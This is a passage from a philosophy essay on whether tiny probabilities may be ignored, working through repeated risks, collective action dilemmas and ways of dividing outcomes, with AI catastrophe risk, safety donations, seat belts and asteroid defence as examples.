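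A threshold without a stated period is therefore incomplete, like a speed limit of 50 without miles or kilometres per hour. Stating the period stops anyone from hiding a risk by dividing it into shorter periods, but doesn't settle which period to use. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 per century, the 10% risk of an AI catastrophe this century is a thousand times too large to ignore. If it is 1 in 10,000 per day, as Buffon's evidence suggests, the daily risk is about 35 times too small to count.

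Choosing a very long period doesn't help either. Kosonen points out that anyone who argues that existential risks are too improbable to matter has to specify a period, because humanity will almost certainly go extinct eventually. Over a long enough period, the probability of extinction would exceed almost any threshold for ignoring it.

A more natural choice is the period that the decision affects. The government in the earlier example is deciding whether to buy a programme that halves the risk for the whole century. Its decision changes the chance of catastrophe on all 36,525 days, so it should compare the total risk with the threshold rather than each day's risk separately.

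That answer works because the government makes only one decision. Suppose instead that a company decides each morning whether to skip a safety check, and that skipping it adds a 2.9-in-a-million chance of catastrophe that day. Skipping the check every day for a century adds up to a 10% chance, but each day's risk is below Buffon's threshold, even if the company describes the catastrophe as broadly as possible. A better description of the outcome can't undo this division of the risk, because the company makes a separate choice each day.

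### Repeated gambles

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs raised this kind of objection to Smith's version of discounting. He argued that people who ignore small enough probabilities will end up accepting any amount of risk for an arbitrarily small reward.

This can happen with a button that pays a hundredth of a cent per press and has a 1-in-20,000 chance each time of killing the person who presses it, whatever happened on earlier presses. Someone with Buffon's threshold ignores the chance of death and presses for the money. The next press offers the same money at the same risk, so they press again. Over 46,000 presses, they would earn at most $4.60 and have about a 90% chance of dying.

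Smith replied in 2016, and Monton gave a similar answer in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. According to Kosonen, both hold that a person must judge relevantly similar choices together. If the total probability of an outcome across those choices is above the threshold, the person should not ignore it in any of them. Someone who expects to face the button 46,000 times should therefore compare the total probability, 90%, with the threshold and refuse to press it even once.

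*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay that defends discounting, recommends adding up the risk before discounting it, which fits common sense. Driving carries a risk of death of about 1 in a million per 500 miles. Someone might wear a seat belt for a single 500-mile drive but go without one on 500 one-mile drives, because the danger seems negligible each time, even though the total distance is the same. Most of the difficulty is in working out how to judge choices together, and the essay points out that Monton doesn't explain how to do this.

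### Which choices belong together

Suppose someone ignores risks below 1 in a million and plans to drive 300 miles and cycle 20. The essay puts the risk of cycling at 1 in a million per 35 miles, so the cycling carries a risk of about 0.6 in a million, and the driving carries about the same. If seat belts and helmets are separate decisions, this person needs neither. If they are one decision, the total risk is above the threshold and both risks count. A reader of the essay raised a similar case and added that one could just as easily split the seat-belt decision into main roads and side roads.

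The author's answer was to group all decisions that might kill the same person. This is sensible, since dying on a bicycle is no better than dying in a car, but it weakens the threshold considerably. If 40,000 similar choices share Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, each can be ignored only if its risk is below about 1 in 400 million. The reader suspected that with a large enough group, discounting would in practice give the same advice as expected utility. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues from a similar starting point that if people think about the long series to which a decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse will prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected moral value.

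But grouping doesn't make every small probability count, because some risks don't accumulate. Suppose the button is either harmless or wired to kill on the first press, and the chance that it is wired is 1 in 20,000. Pressing it 46,000 times is no more dangerous than pressing it once. Kosonen makes the same point about a case in which a huge number of people each pay Pascal's mugger. The mugger either has magical powers or doesn't, so the chance that anyone gets the promised reward stays tiny. A discounter can therefore keep refusing the mugger however often he returns, while still counting the risk of a lifetime of driving.

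This suggests grouping choices that expose someone to the same harm through largely independent chances. That test is better than asking whether the choices look alike, though it can be hard to apply. A company that runs the same AI system every day may not know whether each run carries a fresh risk or whether the risk comes from a single hidden flaw that would already have shown itself.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, doubt that any grouping will work. They argue that a threshold for negligible risks either tells people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as a person's certain death, or is impossible for ordinary people with limited information to use. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), they describe this as a choice between applying the threshold locally or globally. The local version can ignore a certain death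 if time is divided finely enough. If a man is certain to die at some unknown second tomorrow, and each second is equally likely, his chance of dying in any given second is 1 in 86,400, which Buffon would ignore. The global version avoids this, but someone who used it strictly would have to know about every other risk in the group before deciding whether to buckle a seat belt.

### How far ahead to look

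The risk of driving is much larger over fifty years than over a single trip. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips by an American ended in a fatal accident, and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At the average of about 800 trips a year, an American would make 40,000 trips over fifty years, with about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and about a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

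Suppose that a seat belt would prevent every death. Someone with Buffon's threshold who considers one trip at a time sees no reason to wear it. The total risk reaches the threshold after about 350 trips, so the same person would wear the belt if they looked six months ahead but not if they looked only four. People who don't know how much they will drive can average over the possible distances, but the average will depend on guesses about the distant future.

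Counting the risk over the driver's whole remaining lifetime seems less arbitrary, but the last trips cause a problem. With 350 trips left, the remaining risk is just below Buffon's threshold, so the driver stops wearing the belt. One trip earlier, the remaining risk is just above the threshold. But if the driver expects to go without a belt for the last 350 trips, wearing it on that trip removes only that trip's risk, which is negligible. The driver therefore leaves it off then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trip, back to the first.

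Drivers can prevent this by adopting a policy at the start and keeping to it. Kosonen notes that Smith and Monton assume rational people can commit themselves to future choices in this way. Without that assumption, a driver might agree that making 40,000 trips without a seat belt would be foolish and still have no reason to wear one today.

Another reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggested a more practical reason. People who talk themselves out of wearing a seat belt today will find it easier to skip it again tomorrow, so today's choice affects more than one trip. That is probably true of many drivers, but the author replied that the problem doesn't depend on it. Even someone who decides afresh on every trip will never wear a belt if the risk of a single trip is below the threshold.

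### Whether past risks count

The essay also proposes a running total for someone who accepts a series of trades that each slightly lower the chance of a prize. This person ignores the first reduction but remembers it, adds each later one to it, and takes the whole sum into account once it reaches the threshold. Under this rule, someone with Buffon's threshold would ignore the risk of the first press of the button but treat the second as a 1-in-10,000 risk of death.

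This works well for the trades, because all the reductions still affect a prize that the person hasn't yet won. But someone who has pressed the button 1,000 times and survived can no longer die from those presses, and the next one is exactly as dangerous as the first. If the earlier presses counted, people with the same future would treat the same risk differently because of dangers that are already over.

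So a past risk belongs in the total only if it can still cause harm. A company that has released a dangerous AI model may have to count that release for years, since people can keep using copies of the model. It has no reason to count an experiment that finished harmlessly and left nothing behind. But leaving out risks that are over shrinks the total as the series nears its end, so the driver with 350 trips left still needs the earlier commitment.

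### Do people take the long view?

Slovic and colleagues asked why so few motorists wore seat belts even though most knew that belts worked. They suspected that drivers considered one trip at a time and found each trip's danger too small to worry about. They pointed out that people have limited time and attention, and that someone who tried to guard against every hazard could hardly live a productive life.

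Their evidence came partly from an earlier experiment in which people played a farm management game and could insure against five hazards. Each hazard had the same expected loss and the same premium, which was slightly more than that loss. In the game, 73% of players insured against a hazard with a 25% chance of happening, but only 33% insured against one with a 0.2% chance, although they would have lost the farm if it had happened.

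The seat-belt study had 79 participants, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about the risks of either a single trip or a lifetime of 40,000 trips. About 10% of the single-trip group (4 of 41) thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for compulsory seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. When everyone later saw both arguments, 80% found the lifetime one more convincing.

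These differences are large, but the two groups also read different advice, which may account for some of the effect. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important". The study also measured what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that the favourable attitudes might not last or lead anyone to wear a seat belt.

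Seven later studies with 2,391 participants, reported in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, tested whether people who play a gamble many times stop giving special weight to certain gains and to small chances of larger ones. Repetition reduced these tendencies on average but didn't eliminate them, and prompts to think about the long run had no reliable effect on the main results. The studies didn't concern seat belts or fatal risks, so they don't refute the Oregon result, but they suggest that reminding people of the long run may not be enough to change their choices.

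Slovic and colleagues thought that if drivers couldn't keep the lifetime risk in mind, strictly enforced seat-belt laws or devices such as air bags might be the only way to protect most of them. An air bag also avoids the problem of repeated choices, because the buyer's single decision when choosing the car covers every trip it will make.

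## What if no single company or donor makes a noticeable difference?

A car buyer who chooses an air bag makes one decision that covers every trip, but nobody can make one decision for the whole AI industry. Many companies each add slightly to the risk of catastrophe, and many donors and researchers each reduce it slightly. If they all ignore small probabilities, each may ignore the effect of their own choices.

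### Companies that each add a little risk

Suppose that 20 developers each release 10 AI models a year for 10 years, and that every release has a 9-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens with the others. The figures are invented, but they put each release just below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so a developer with that threshold ignores the danger every time. There are 2,000 releases, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

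1 − 0.99991²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 16.5%

The total passes 10% after 1,171 releases, which takes less than six years.

Ignoring the risk leads to a large expected loss here. Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe would lower utility by 1,000 units, and that a test would make a release safe but lower utility by 0.01 units. The test prevents an expected loss of 0.00009 × 1,000 = 0.09 units, nine times the loss it causes, but a developer who treats the risk as zero has no reason to run it. Testing all 2,000 models would lower utility by 20 units and remove a 16.5% chance of losing 1,000.

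These developers could correct the mistake by adding up the risks of their own releases. Each developer's 100 releases carry a total risk of about 0.9%, far above the threshold. But suppose the same 2,000 models come from 2,000 companies that release one each. No company then has other releases to add, and the total risk from all 2,000 models is still 16.5%.

A naive discounter may still avoid the problem by describing the outcome more broadly. "Our model causes a catastrophe" has a probability of 9 in 100,000, but "AI causes a catastrophe" has a probability of 16.5%. A company that uses the broader description doesn't ignore the outcome, so it counts in full the small reduction in risk from its own test. Oddly, the company then tests its model only because its rivals are dangerous, and would ignore the same risk if it were the world's only developer. A state discounter can't avoid the problem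 this way, because the state in which the company's own test makes the difference is still too improbable to count.

The total also depends on how the releases are related. In every row of this table, a single release has a 9-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Relation between the releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No two can both cause one | 18% |
| All are independent | 16.5% |
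| There is a 10% chance that every release carries ten times the risk, and otherwise none carries any | 8.3% |
| Each developer's 100 models are either all catastrophic or all safe | 0.18% |
| All 2,000 models are either catastrophic or safe together | 0.009% |

Real developers use similar methods, so their models may well share flaws, in which case the figure for independent releases is too high. But the total becomes negligible only if the correlation is nearly complete. In the fourth row, each developer's 100 releases all succeed or fail together, so their combined risk is only 9 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. The 20 developers together still create a risk 18 times that threshold.

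### A donation that almost certainly changes nothing

People who try to reduce the risk face a similar difficulty. Kosonen describes a donor called Shivani, who can give $10,000 either to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, or to AI safety work. The bed nets would save about 2.5 lives, which Kosonen simplifies to two lives for certain. The gift to AI safety would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years by 1 in 10 billion.

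That last figure comes from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They assume a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe this century, which Kosonen quotes, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. A billion dollars then lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, and Shivani's share is a hundred-thousandth of that. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves, so Kosonen's 2022 calculation illustrates an argument rather than measuring what a donation would do today.

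On these figures, expected utility favours AI safety if a catastrophe would prevent more than 25 billion future lives, since a 1-in-10-billion chance of saving 25 billion lives is worth 2.5 lives. This is the kind of reasoning behind longtermism, the view that the effects of our choices on the far future matter most. To see how a discounter could resist it, Kosonen compares the donation with doing nothing, in three states:

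| | Catastrophe whatever she does (about 0.1%) | Her donation is decisive (1 in 10 billion) | No catastrophe whatever she does (about 99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The donation improves the result only in the middle column. A state discounter with a threshold above 1 in 10 billion ignores that column, so for them donating to AI safety is no better than doing nothing. The bed nets save two people for certain, so Shivani should buy them instead. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument.

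Shivani can accept that AI is dangerous and still reach this conclusion. She ignores only her own chance of preventing a catastrophe, not the 0.1% chance that one happens, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. If the total risk were 10% and $1 billion still prevented 1% of catastrophes, her chance of preventing one would be a hundred times larger, but still only 1 in 100 million.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. If the effect of a donation is proportional to its size, the smallest donation that each historical threshold allows someone to take seriously is:

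| Threshold | If the total risk is 0.1% | If the total risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Condorcet | about $690 million | about $6.9 million |
| Monton | about 5 cents | about a twentieth of a cent |

Shivani can therefore ignore the benefit under Condorcet's threshold but not under Monton's. Condorcet's threshold, however, has the strange consequence that at a total risk of 0.1%, a single donor with $1 billion should count the benefit, while 100,000 donors with $10,000 each should all ignore it. The total money and its effect are the same in both cases.

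### When everyone stands aside

Kosonen tests the No Difference Argument with a case in which everybody follows it. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, but if enough of them fire, one will probably hit the asteroid. Firing has a small downside.

Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If they all fire, the chance of stopping it is about 99.3%. But a crew that expects nobody else to fire has only a 1-in-20,000 chance of making a difference. A crew that expects all the others to fire has an even smaller chance, about 1 in 3 million, because its shot matters only if every other shot misses. Under Buffon's threshold, each crew ignores its chance either way and saves the cost of firing. The asteroid then hits, although the crews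 could almost certainly have prevented it.

In another version, many asteroids are approaching, each with a tiny chance of hitting, and each defence system can aim at only one of them. The defence systems correspond to the developers, who each control one small part of a large risk.

Following Derek Parfit, Kosonen calls such a case an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by those same standards. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, it can arise among people who share the same aims, as when the asteroid crews are all perfectly unselfish and want the same thing.

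Expected utility often resolves such cases. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but if it does, it affects millions of people, so it can still be worth casting. This answer relies on a small probability, which a discounter ignores, so a discounter can't give it.

Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that, even without thresholds, people can produce a worse result together if each is averse to risk in the difference they make themselves. In their example, two donors can each save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed, which means that gambling is risky for each donor's own record but certain to save four lives in total if both do it. If both donors avoid the risk and choose the safe option, they also save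 four lives, but they cause two small harms that they would have avoided by gambling.

### Counting other people's choices

A discounter can escape these dilemmas by accepting what Kosonen calls Collective Difference-Making. It requires people to take others' choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen describes two ways to do this.

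One response is for everybody to adopt a threshold low enough to prevent such dilemmas. The asteroid crews would need a threshold of about 1 in 3 million or lower, and Shivani would need one of 1 in 10 billion or lower. But people can divide a contribution much further than that. On Kosonen's figures, a donation of one cent has a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is the same probability that Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise. If the threshold were low enough for the cent to count, the mugger's offer would count too, and the threshold was supposed to exclude that offer.

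The other way is to keep the threshold but apply it to everyone's choices together. If the total probability is above the threshold, nobody may ignore their part of it. This extends Smith and Monton's rule for one person's choices over time to the choices of different people. The total only determines whether Shivani may ignore her part. If she may not, she still multiplies the value of the future by 1 in 10 billion, the probability her own money contributes.

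Kosonen thinks the pooled chance is large enough in her case, because $1 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. Buffon would ignore that chance too. But it assumes a deliberately cautious 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and Kosonen cites a median expert estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe at any time. If $1 billion prevented 1% of that larger risk, the pooled chance would be 1 in 2,000, and Buffon would have to count it.

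Pooling does not make Pascal's mugger worth paying, because however many people pay him, they all depend on the same fact about his powers. If all eight billion people on Earth instead met different muggers with independent powers, the chance that at least one was honest would be about 8 in 10 million. That is still below Buffon's threshold, which would take about a trillion such muggers to reach. Even this estimate is too high, since all the muggers' promises depend on whether magic is possible at all.

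Each shot at the asteroid, by contrast, adds to the chance of success. Donations to AI safety presumably do too, though they add less as the best projects get the money they need. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats a $10 donation as part of humanity's whole effort to reduce such risks. But it says that if the good organisations already had all the money they could use, it would be fine to ignore a researcher whose work lowered the risk by 1 in 10²⁰.

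### Why one donor should care about the total

Shivani can decide whether to give her own $10,000, but not whether everyone else gives. The correct probability that her decision matters is 1 in 10 billion, so it is unclear why she should compare a different number with the threshold. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes the related objection that people's choices about seat belts influence their own later choices, but people have much less influence over what the rest of humanity does about existential risk.

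Kosonen lists several possible answers. Some philosophers hold that groups have reasons to act, just as individuals do, even if their members have never coordinated. If the asteroid crews together have a reason to stop the asteroid, each crew may have a reason to do its part. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help cause a result without being decisive, as long as it is still open whether the result will happen and whether enough people will act. On this view, one vote can help elect a candidate who wins by a thousand votes. But Kosonen notes that Nefsky may not regard the asteroid as a case of this kind, because each shot has its own chance of success regardless of what the other crews do.

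Rule-consequentialism gives a simpler answer. It tells people to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. General acceptance of a rule to fire at asteroids would save the Earth, so each person should fire even if their own chance of making a difference is small. But a consequentialist who judges each act by its own results has no reason to accept this answer.

Evidential decision theory, which doesn't require rules, recommends the act whose expected results are best given that one chooses it, even if the act doesn't cause them. Suppose Shivani is so similar to 100,000 other donors that if she gives, they almost certainly will too. Given that she gives, the chance of preventing a catastrophe is close to 1 in 100,000. Causal decision theory, the main rival, counts only what her own gift causes, so the chance stays at 1 in 10 billion. The evidential answer also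 weakens as the donors become less alike. If they decide for unrelated reasons, her choice is little evidence of theirs, and she faces the dilemma again.

### Who belongs to the group?

Anyone who pools choices has to decide whose choices to include. Kosonen asks whether to count those of small children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI systems. An evidential decision theorist can include others in proportion to their similarity to the person choosing. Another option is to include only people who are working towards a common goal, but new dilemmas can then arise between the group and everyone outside it. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with an asteroid heading for it and one unreliable defence system. If the inhabitants of each planet consider only their own chance of stopping the asteroid, nobody fires and every planet is lost, even though at least one would probably survive if they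 all fired.

Adding up everyone's risks makes a decision depend on people who have nothing to do with it. Under Buffon's threshold, a sole developer may ignore a 9-in-100,000 risk. If a second developer takes an independent risk of the same size, the total is about 18 in 100,000, and neither may ignore it. If the group has no boundaries, this holds even when the second developer lives in a distant galaxy and could never harm anyone on Earth. Most people would say that the first developer's duties can't depend on what such a distant developer does.

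If the group is large enough, very few probabilities are small enough to ignore, which also happens when one person pools a lifetime of choices. A smaller group keeps the threshold useful but allows more Each-We Dilemmas, and Kosonen doesn't suggest a group size that avoids both problems.

In practice, people also don't know what choices others face. A developer may not know how many models its rivals plan to release or how dangerous those models are. Kosonen points out that estimating the size of the group of agents facing similar choices can become circular. Suppose someone thinks there is a tiny probability that the group includes countless others. Ignoring that possibility leaves them with a small group, which seems to justify ignoring it, while counting it leaves them with an enormous group, which seems to justify counting it.

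Kosonen also leaves several details open, including whether it is enough that many people face the choice or whether many of them must also be willing to act. The difference would matter to an asteroid crew that knows the other 99,999 crews have gone home. If facing the choice is enough, the other crews' choices might still justify pooling, even though those crews will never fire.

Kosonen doesn't try to solve these problems, because the argument against the No Difference Argument works either way. If people should pool their choices, Shivani can't dismiss the difference that she and others make together. If they shouldn't, discounting leads to Each-We Dilemmas, which makes it implausible. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) again concludes that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism. A committed discounter might accept the dilemmas to avoid Pascal's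 mugger, but would then have to accept that the asteroid hits.

### A duty for societies but not for individuals

We can keep the threshold without pooling everybody's choices by applying it to whoever makes the decision. A government that spends $1 billion has a much larger chance of making a difference than a donor with $10,000, so the government may have a duty that the donor lacks.

Greaves and MacAskill take this possibility seriously. They point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a society's 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is ten times larger. They find no convincing everyday comparison for a donor's 1-in-10-billion chance. The nearest is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion, but they suspect that this reduction isn't why people wear seat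 belts. They still lean towards treating individuals and societies alike, because they don't trust people's intuitions about very low probabilities.

Keven Bisson draws the opposite conclusion in *In Defense of Timidity*, which Bisson presented at McGill University's *Work-in-Progress Session* in 2024 while a doctoral student. Bisson argues that people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and that therefore only societies can have a duty to put the far future first. On this view, individuals may give to people alive today or choose a career they like.

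Bisson's main example is a $4,000 donation with a 1-in-125-trillion chance of preventing extinction by a pandemic. The threshold Bisson uses for illustration, one in a trillion, easily excludes this donation. It would not exclude Shivani's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which is a hundred times larger than the threshold. But Bisson lets the threshold vary with context between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion, and Shivani's chance falls within that range. Whether individuals may ignore AI risk therefore depends on which threshold applies, and for simplicity Bisson assumes that individual contributions fall below it.

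Kosonen notes that some individuals may have a non-negligible chance of making a difference, including some very large donors and some people who work on the problem directly. They can't be excused under Bisson's division just because they are not societies.

Assigning the duty to a society raises a further difficulty, because a society can act only through its members. A parliament can take $10,000 from each of 100,000 taxpayers and compare the effect of the whole $1 billion with the threshold, without asking whether any one payment is decisive. But voters have to elect that parliament, and each voter has only a tiny chance of deciding the result. If voters may ignore every chance that small, they may ignore their only way of making their society do its duty.

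Bisson's conclusion also concerns only how people may use their own money and careers. Being allowed to give to a malaria charity instead of AI safety doesn't make it permissible to release a dangerous model, so the conclusion does little to justify what the 2,000 companies do when each adds 9 in 100,000 to everybody's risk.

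## Is there a correct way to divide the possibilities?

A driver on a single trip, a company with a single release and a government with a list of 1,001 scenarios can all make the mistake of comparing too small a piece of a risk with the threshold. They could avoid it by always using the correct way to divide the possibilities, if there is one. Philosophers have proposed several candidates.

### Three demands that conflict

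Someone who ignores small probabilities will probably want to accept all of the following:

1. A person ignores every event with a probability below t.
2. A person who ignores two events that can't both happen also ignores the event that either of them happens.
3. A person never ignores a probable event.

Let C be the AI catastrophe with a probability of 10%, divided as before into 1,001 equally likely, exclusive scenarios, C₁ to C₁₀₀₁. Each scenario's probability is below Buffon's threshold, so by the first demand the person must ignore every scenario. Since they ignore C₁ and C₂, by the second demand they must also ignore "C₁ or C₂". That event and C₃ can't both happen either, so they must also ignore "C₁ or C₂ or C₃". After 1,000 such steps they are ignoring C, which violates the third demand.

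The same steps work for any event that one can divide into finitely many pieces that each have a probability below t. If one can divide all the possibilities this way, the person ends up ignoring the certainty that something will happen.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith calls the two-event case the "disjunction problem". (He is not the Smith who defended discounting in 2014.) A homeowner wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the homeowner may ignore the risk of blue asbestos and the risk of brown asbestos, which are 1 in 20,000 each, but not the 1 in 10,000 risk of asbestos of either kind.

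Any repair has to weaken at least one of the three demands. Giving up the second would let the government ignore each scenario while taking the catastrophe seriously, much as someone might believe that each lottery ticket will lose while knowing that one will win. But the government has to use these probabilities in a calculation, and if it enters 0 for every scenario and 10% for all of them together, the scenario probabilities don't add up to the total. If it were offered 1,001 programmes that each prevent one scenario at a cost of 0.01 units, it would also refuse every one, yet it would pay 10.01 units for the same programmes as a package.

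Giving up the third demand means accepting that people are sometimes permitted to ignore probable events. Few discounters would want to say this, since the appeal of their view was that it ignores only improbable ones.

That leaves the first demand. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) considers limiting the total probability that a person may ignore. Pruss begins with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 9,999, there are 10,001 equally likely results, and the average payout is $4,999. The game is clearly worth playing, but a discounter with Buffon's threshold ignores every result. If the results they ignore can have a total probability of at most 1 in 10,000, they can drop only one, and the game keeps nearly all its value. The same limit would let the government drop only one of its 1,001 scenarios.

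This solves the original problem, but Pruss objects that it leaves open which possibilities to drop. For example, a deal might carry an 8-in-100,000 chance of an enormous gain and the same chance of an equally enormous loss. The limit allows a person to ignore either of these but not both, so whether they think the deal wonderful or terrible depends on which one they ignore. Pruss proposes trimming the best and worst results, which is closely related to tail discounting.

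The other way to weaken the first demand is to apply the threshold only to events on some correct list, as most proposals do.

### As much detail as possible

Choosing the most detailed list, on the grounds that it leaves out the least, doesn't settle whether the homeowner should drill. The homeowner would drill if the list only distinguished blue from brown asbestos. But Martin Smith points out that the dust could also contain plaster, wood or concrete in millions of slightly different mixtures. If the list includes all of these, every possible result of drilling falls below the threshold, and the calculation breaks down as it did with the pack of cards.

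A relative threshold, which Smith credits to Lee-Stronach, prevents the breakdown. Under it, a person ignores an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome, so at least one outcome always remains. But if the possibilities are divided so finely that all the outcomes are about equally probable, the person ignores none of them and simply maximises expected utility.

Barrington adds that a relative threshold makes the verdict depend on how people divide the good outcomes. With a relative threshold of 1 in 10,000, the government would need 1,112 equal scenarios instead of 1,001 to ignore the catastrophe, because each scenario must be 10,000 times less likely than the 90% chance of a safe century. If someone then divided the safe century into two equally likely kinds, the most probable outcome would have a probability of only 45%, and the government could no longer ignore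 any of the 1,112 scenarios.

### Outcomes that are equally good

Kosonen thinks the most obvious non-arbitrary method is individuation by preference, which counts two outcomes as different if and only if the person choosing prefers one to the other. The homeowner has no reason to prefer blue asbestos to brown, so there is a single outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. Drowning in a river flood and drowning in a sea flood also count as one outcome if they are equally bad. Under this method, therefore, no one can divide a risk merely by describing it in more words.

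Individuation by preference fails when the outcomes differ slightly in value. Kosonen's example is human extinction on 15 February 2022 and on 16 February 2022. The later date is a little better because everyone gets another day. For eight billion people, that adds up to about 22 million years of life, so preferring the later date is not silly. A naive discounter must then count each day as a separate outcome and so, with Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, ignore the whole 10% risk. Earlier, counting by the day was a choice a careless or dishonest discounter might make, but individuation by preference requires it. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen observes that even a second might add a little value.

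The method also makes the verdict depend on whether someone cares exactly when extinction happens, which shouldn't affect it. Someone who thinks extinction is equally bad whenever it happens treats the 10% as one outcome and counts it. Someone who agrees about everything else, but would prefer extinction to come a day later, splits the 10% into many less likely outcomes and ignores them all.

A similar principle, which Kosonen quotes from Broome, counts outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. That would stop people from dividing outcomes by whim, but it would still let them divide extinction by the day it happens, since it is rational to prefer that everyone live a day longer.

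In some cases, every possible outcome falls below any threshold above zero. Kosonen imagines an ideally sharp dart that lands on a board where every point gives a different utility. The probability of hitting any particular point may be zero. A discounter could normally lower the threshold until some outcomes counted, but that would not work here. Kosonen allows that one might set such cases aside as rare in practice. They look less rare if the timing of events matters, because the moment of a catastrophe varies continuously, like the position of the dart.

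Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, make the same objection using a prize of a random length of happy life, up to one year. They also imagine the devil offering a discounter ten years of happy life with a probability of 1/2. The discounter should accept if "ten years of happy life" counts as one outcome, but should be indifferent if it is divided into many slightly different ways those years might go, each with a probability below the threshold. Indifference is plainly wrong here. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that the common form of discounting is "fatally flawed" and propose tail discounting instead.

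### Merging outcomes that are close together

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to save the common form by adding up neighbouring outcomes before discounting. On the dartboard, the discounter would merge nearby points into patches, each just large enough for its probability to reach the threshold. With Buffon's threshold and a constant yearly risk, the possible dates of an AI catastrophe would merge into periods of a little over a month, and the discounter would count essentially the full 10%.

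The essay then describes a problem with its own proposal. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and someone can exchange one certain unit of utility for a gamble with a 1-in-1.5-million chance of paying ten million units, an equal chance of paying one unit, and no payout otherwise. Each prize's probability is below the threshold. Merging the prizes gives a 1.3-in-a-million chance of about five million units on average, which is above the threshold and worth about 6.7 units, so the person takes the gamble. But almost all of that value comes from the ten-million-unit prize, which the threshold was supposed to exclude.

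To prevent this, the essay merges outcomes only if their values are similar, for instance if the larger is no more than ten times the smaller. The discounter then ignores both prizes in that gamble. If the prizes were instead nine million and ten million units, they would be merged and the discounter would count them. The essay's reason is that similar outcomes combine more naturally than dissimilar ones. This is plausible, and it explains why extinction on a Tuesday and extinction on a Wednesday belong together.

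It doesn't explain why the limit should be ten rather than five or fifty, and the essay acknowledges that the limit is one more number to choose. Even a fixed limit doesn't settle which outcomes to merge. For example, there could be three mutually exclusive AI disasters, each with a probability of 6 in 100,000, that would kill 20 million, 100 million and 500 million people. The middle death toll is within a factor of ten of both the others, but the largest is 25 times the smallest. The rule would therefore let a discounter with Buffon's threshold either merge the two smaller disasters and ignore the largest, for an expected 7,200 deaths, or merge the two larger ones and ignore the smallest, for an expected 36,000.

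The essay also concedes that the method can't handle a prospect with two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times as valuable as the one before. No two outcomes are close enough in value to merge, so the discounter ignores them all. The essay replies that no theory deals sensibly with such a prospect, because its expected value is far from almost all of its possible results. That reply is fair for such an extreme example, but it doesn't apply to the three disasters, which are not extreme.

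### A threshold that moves

Perhaps the threshold should fall as the division becomes finer. Doris, the commander whose faulty missile would hit one of two buildings, has a 0.4% risk split into two risks of 0.2%. If the split also halves her threshold, from 0.3% to 0.15%, she must count both risks and may not fire. She then gets the same verdict as Boris, whose risk is undivided.

Barrington rejects this solution because of a third commander, Morris. His missile is slightly safer than Boris's, with a malfunction risk just under the threshold, say 0.29%, so he ignores the risk and is permitted to fire. Now someone offers Morris a prize if the test succeeds, drawn at random from 400 prizes of different values. Each combination of a successful test and a particular prize has a probability of about 0.25%. All the outcomes are now below the 0.3% threshold, so Morris has to lower it to have anything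 left to consider. But any threshold low enough to include the successes also includes the malfunction, which is more likely than any of them. Morris is no longer permitted to fire, although the prizes only make firing more attractive.

With the finite values used earlier for Boris and Doris, it is wrong for Morris to fire under ordinary expected utility, with or without modest prizes. Under the moving threshold, firing is wrong only because of the prizes.

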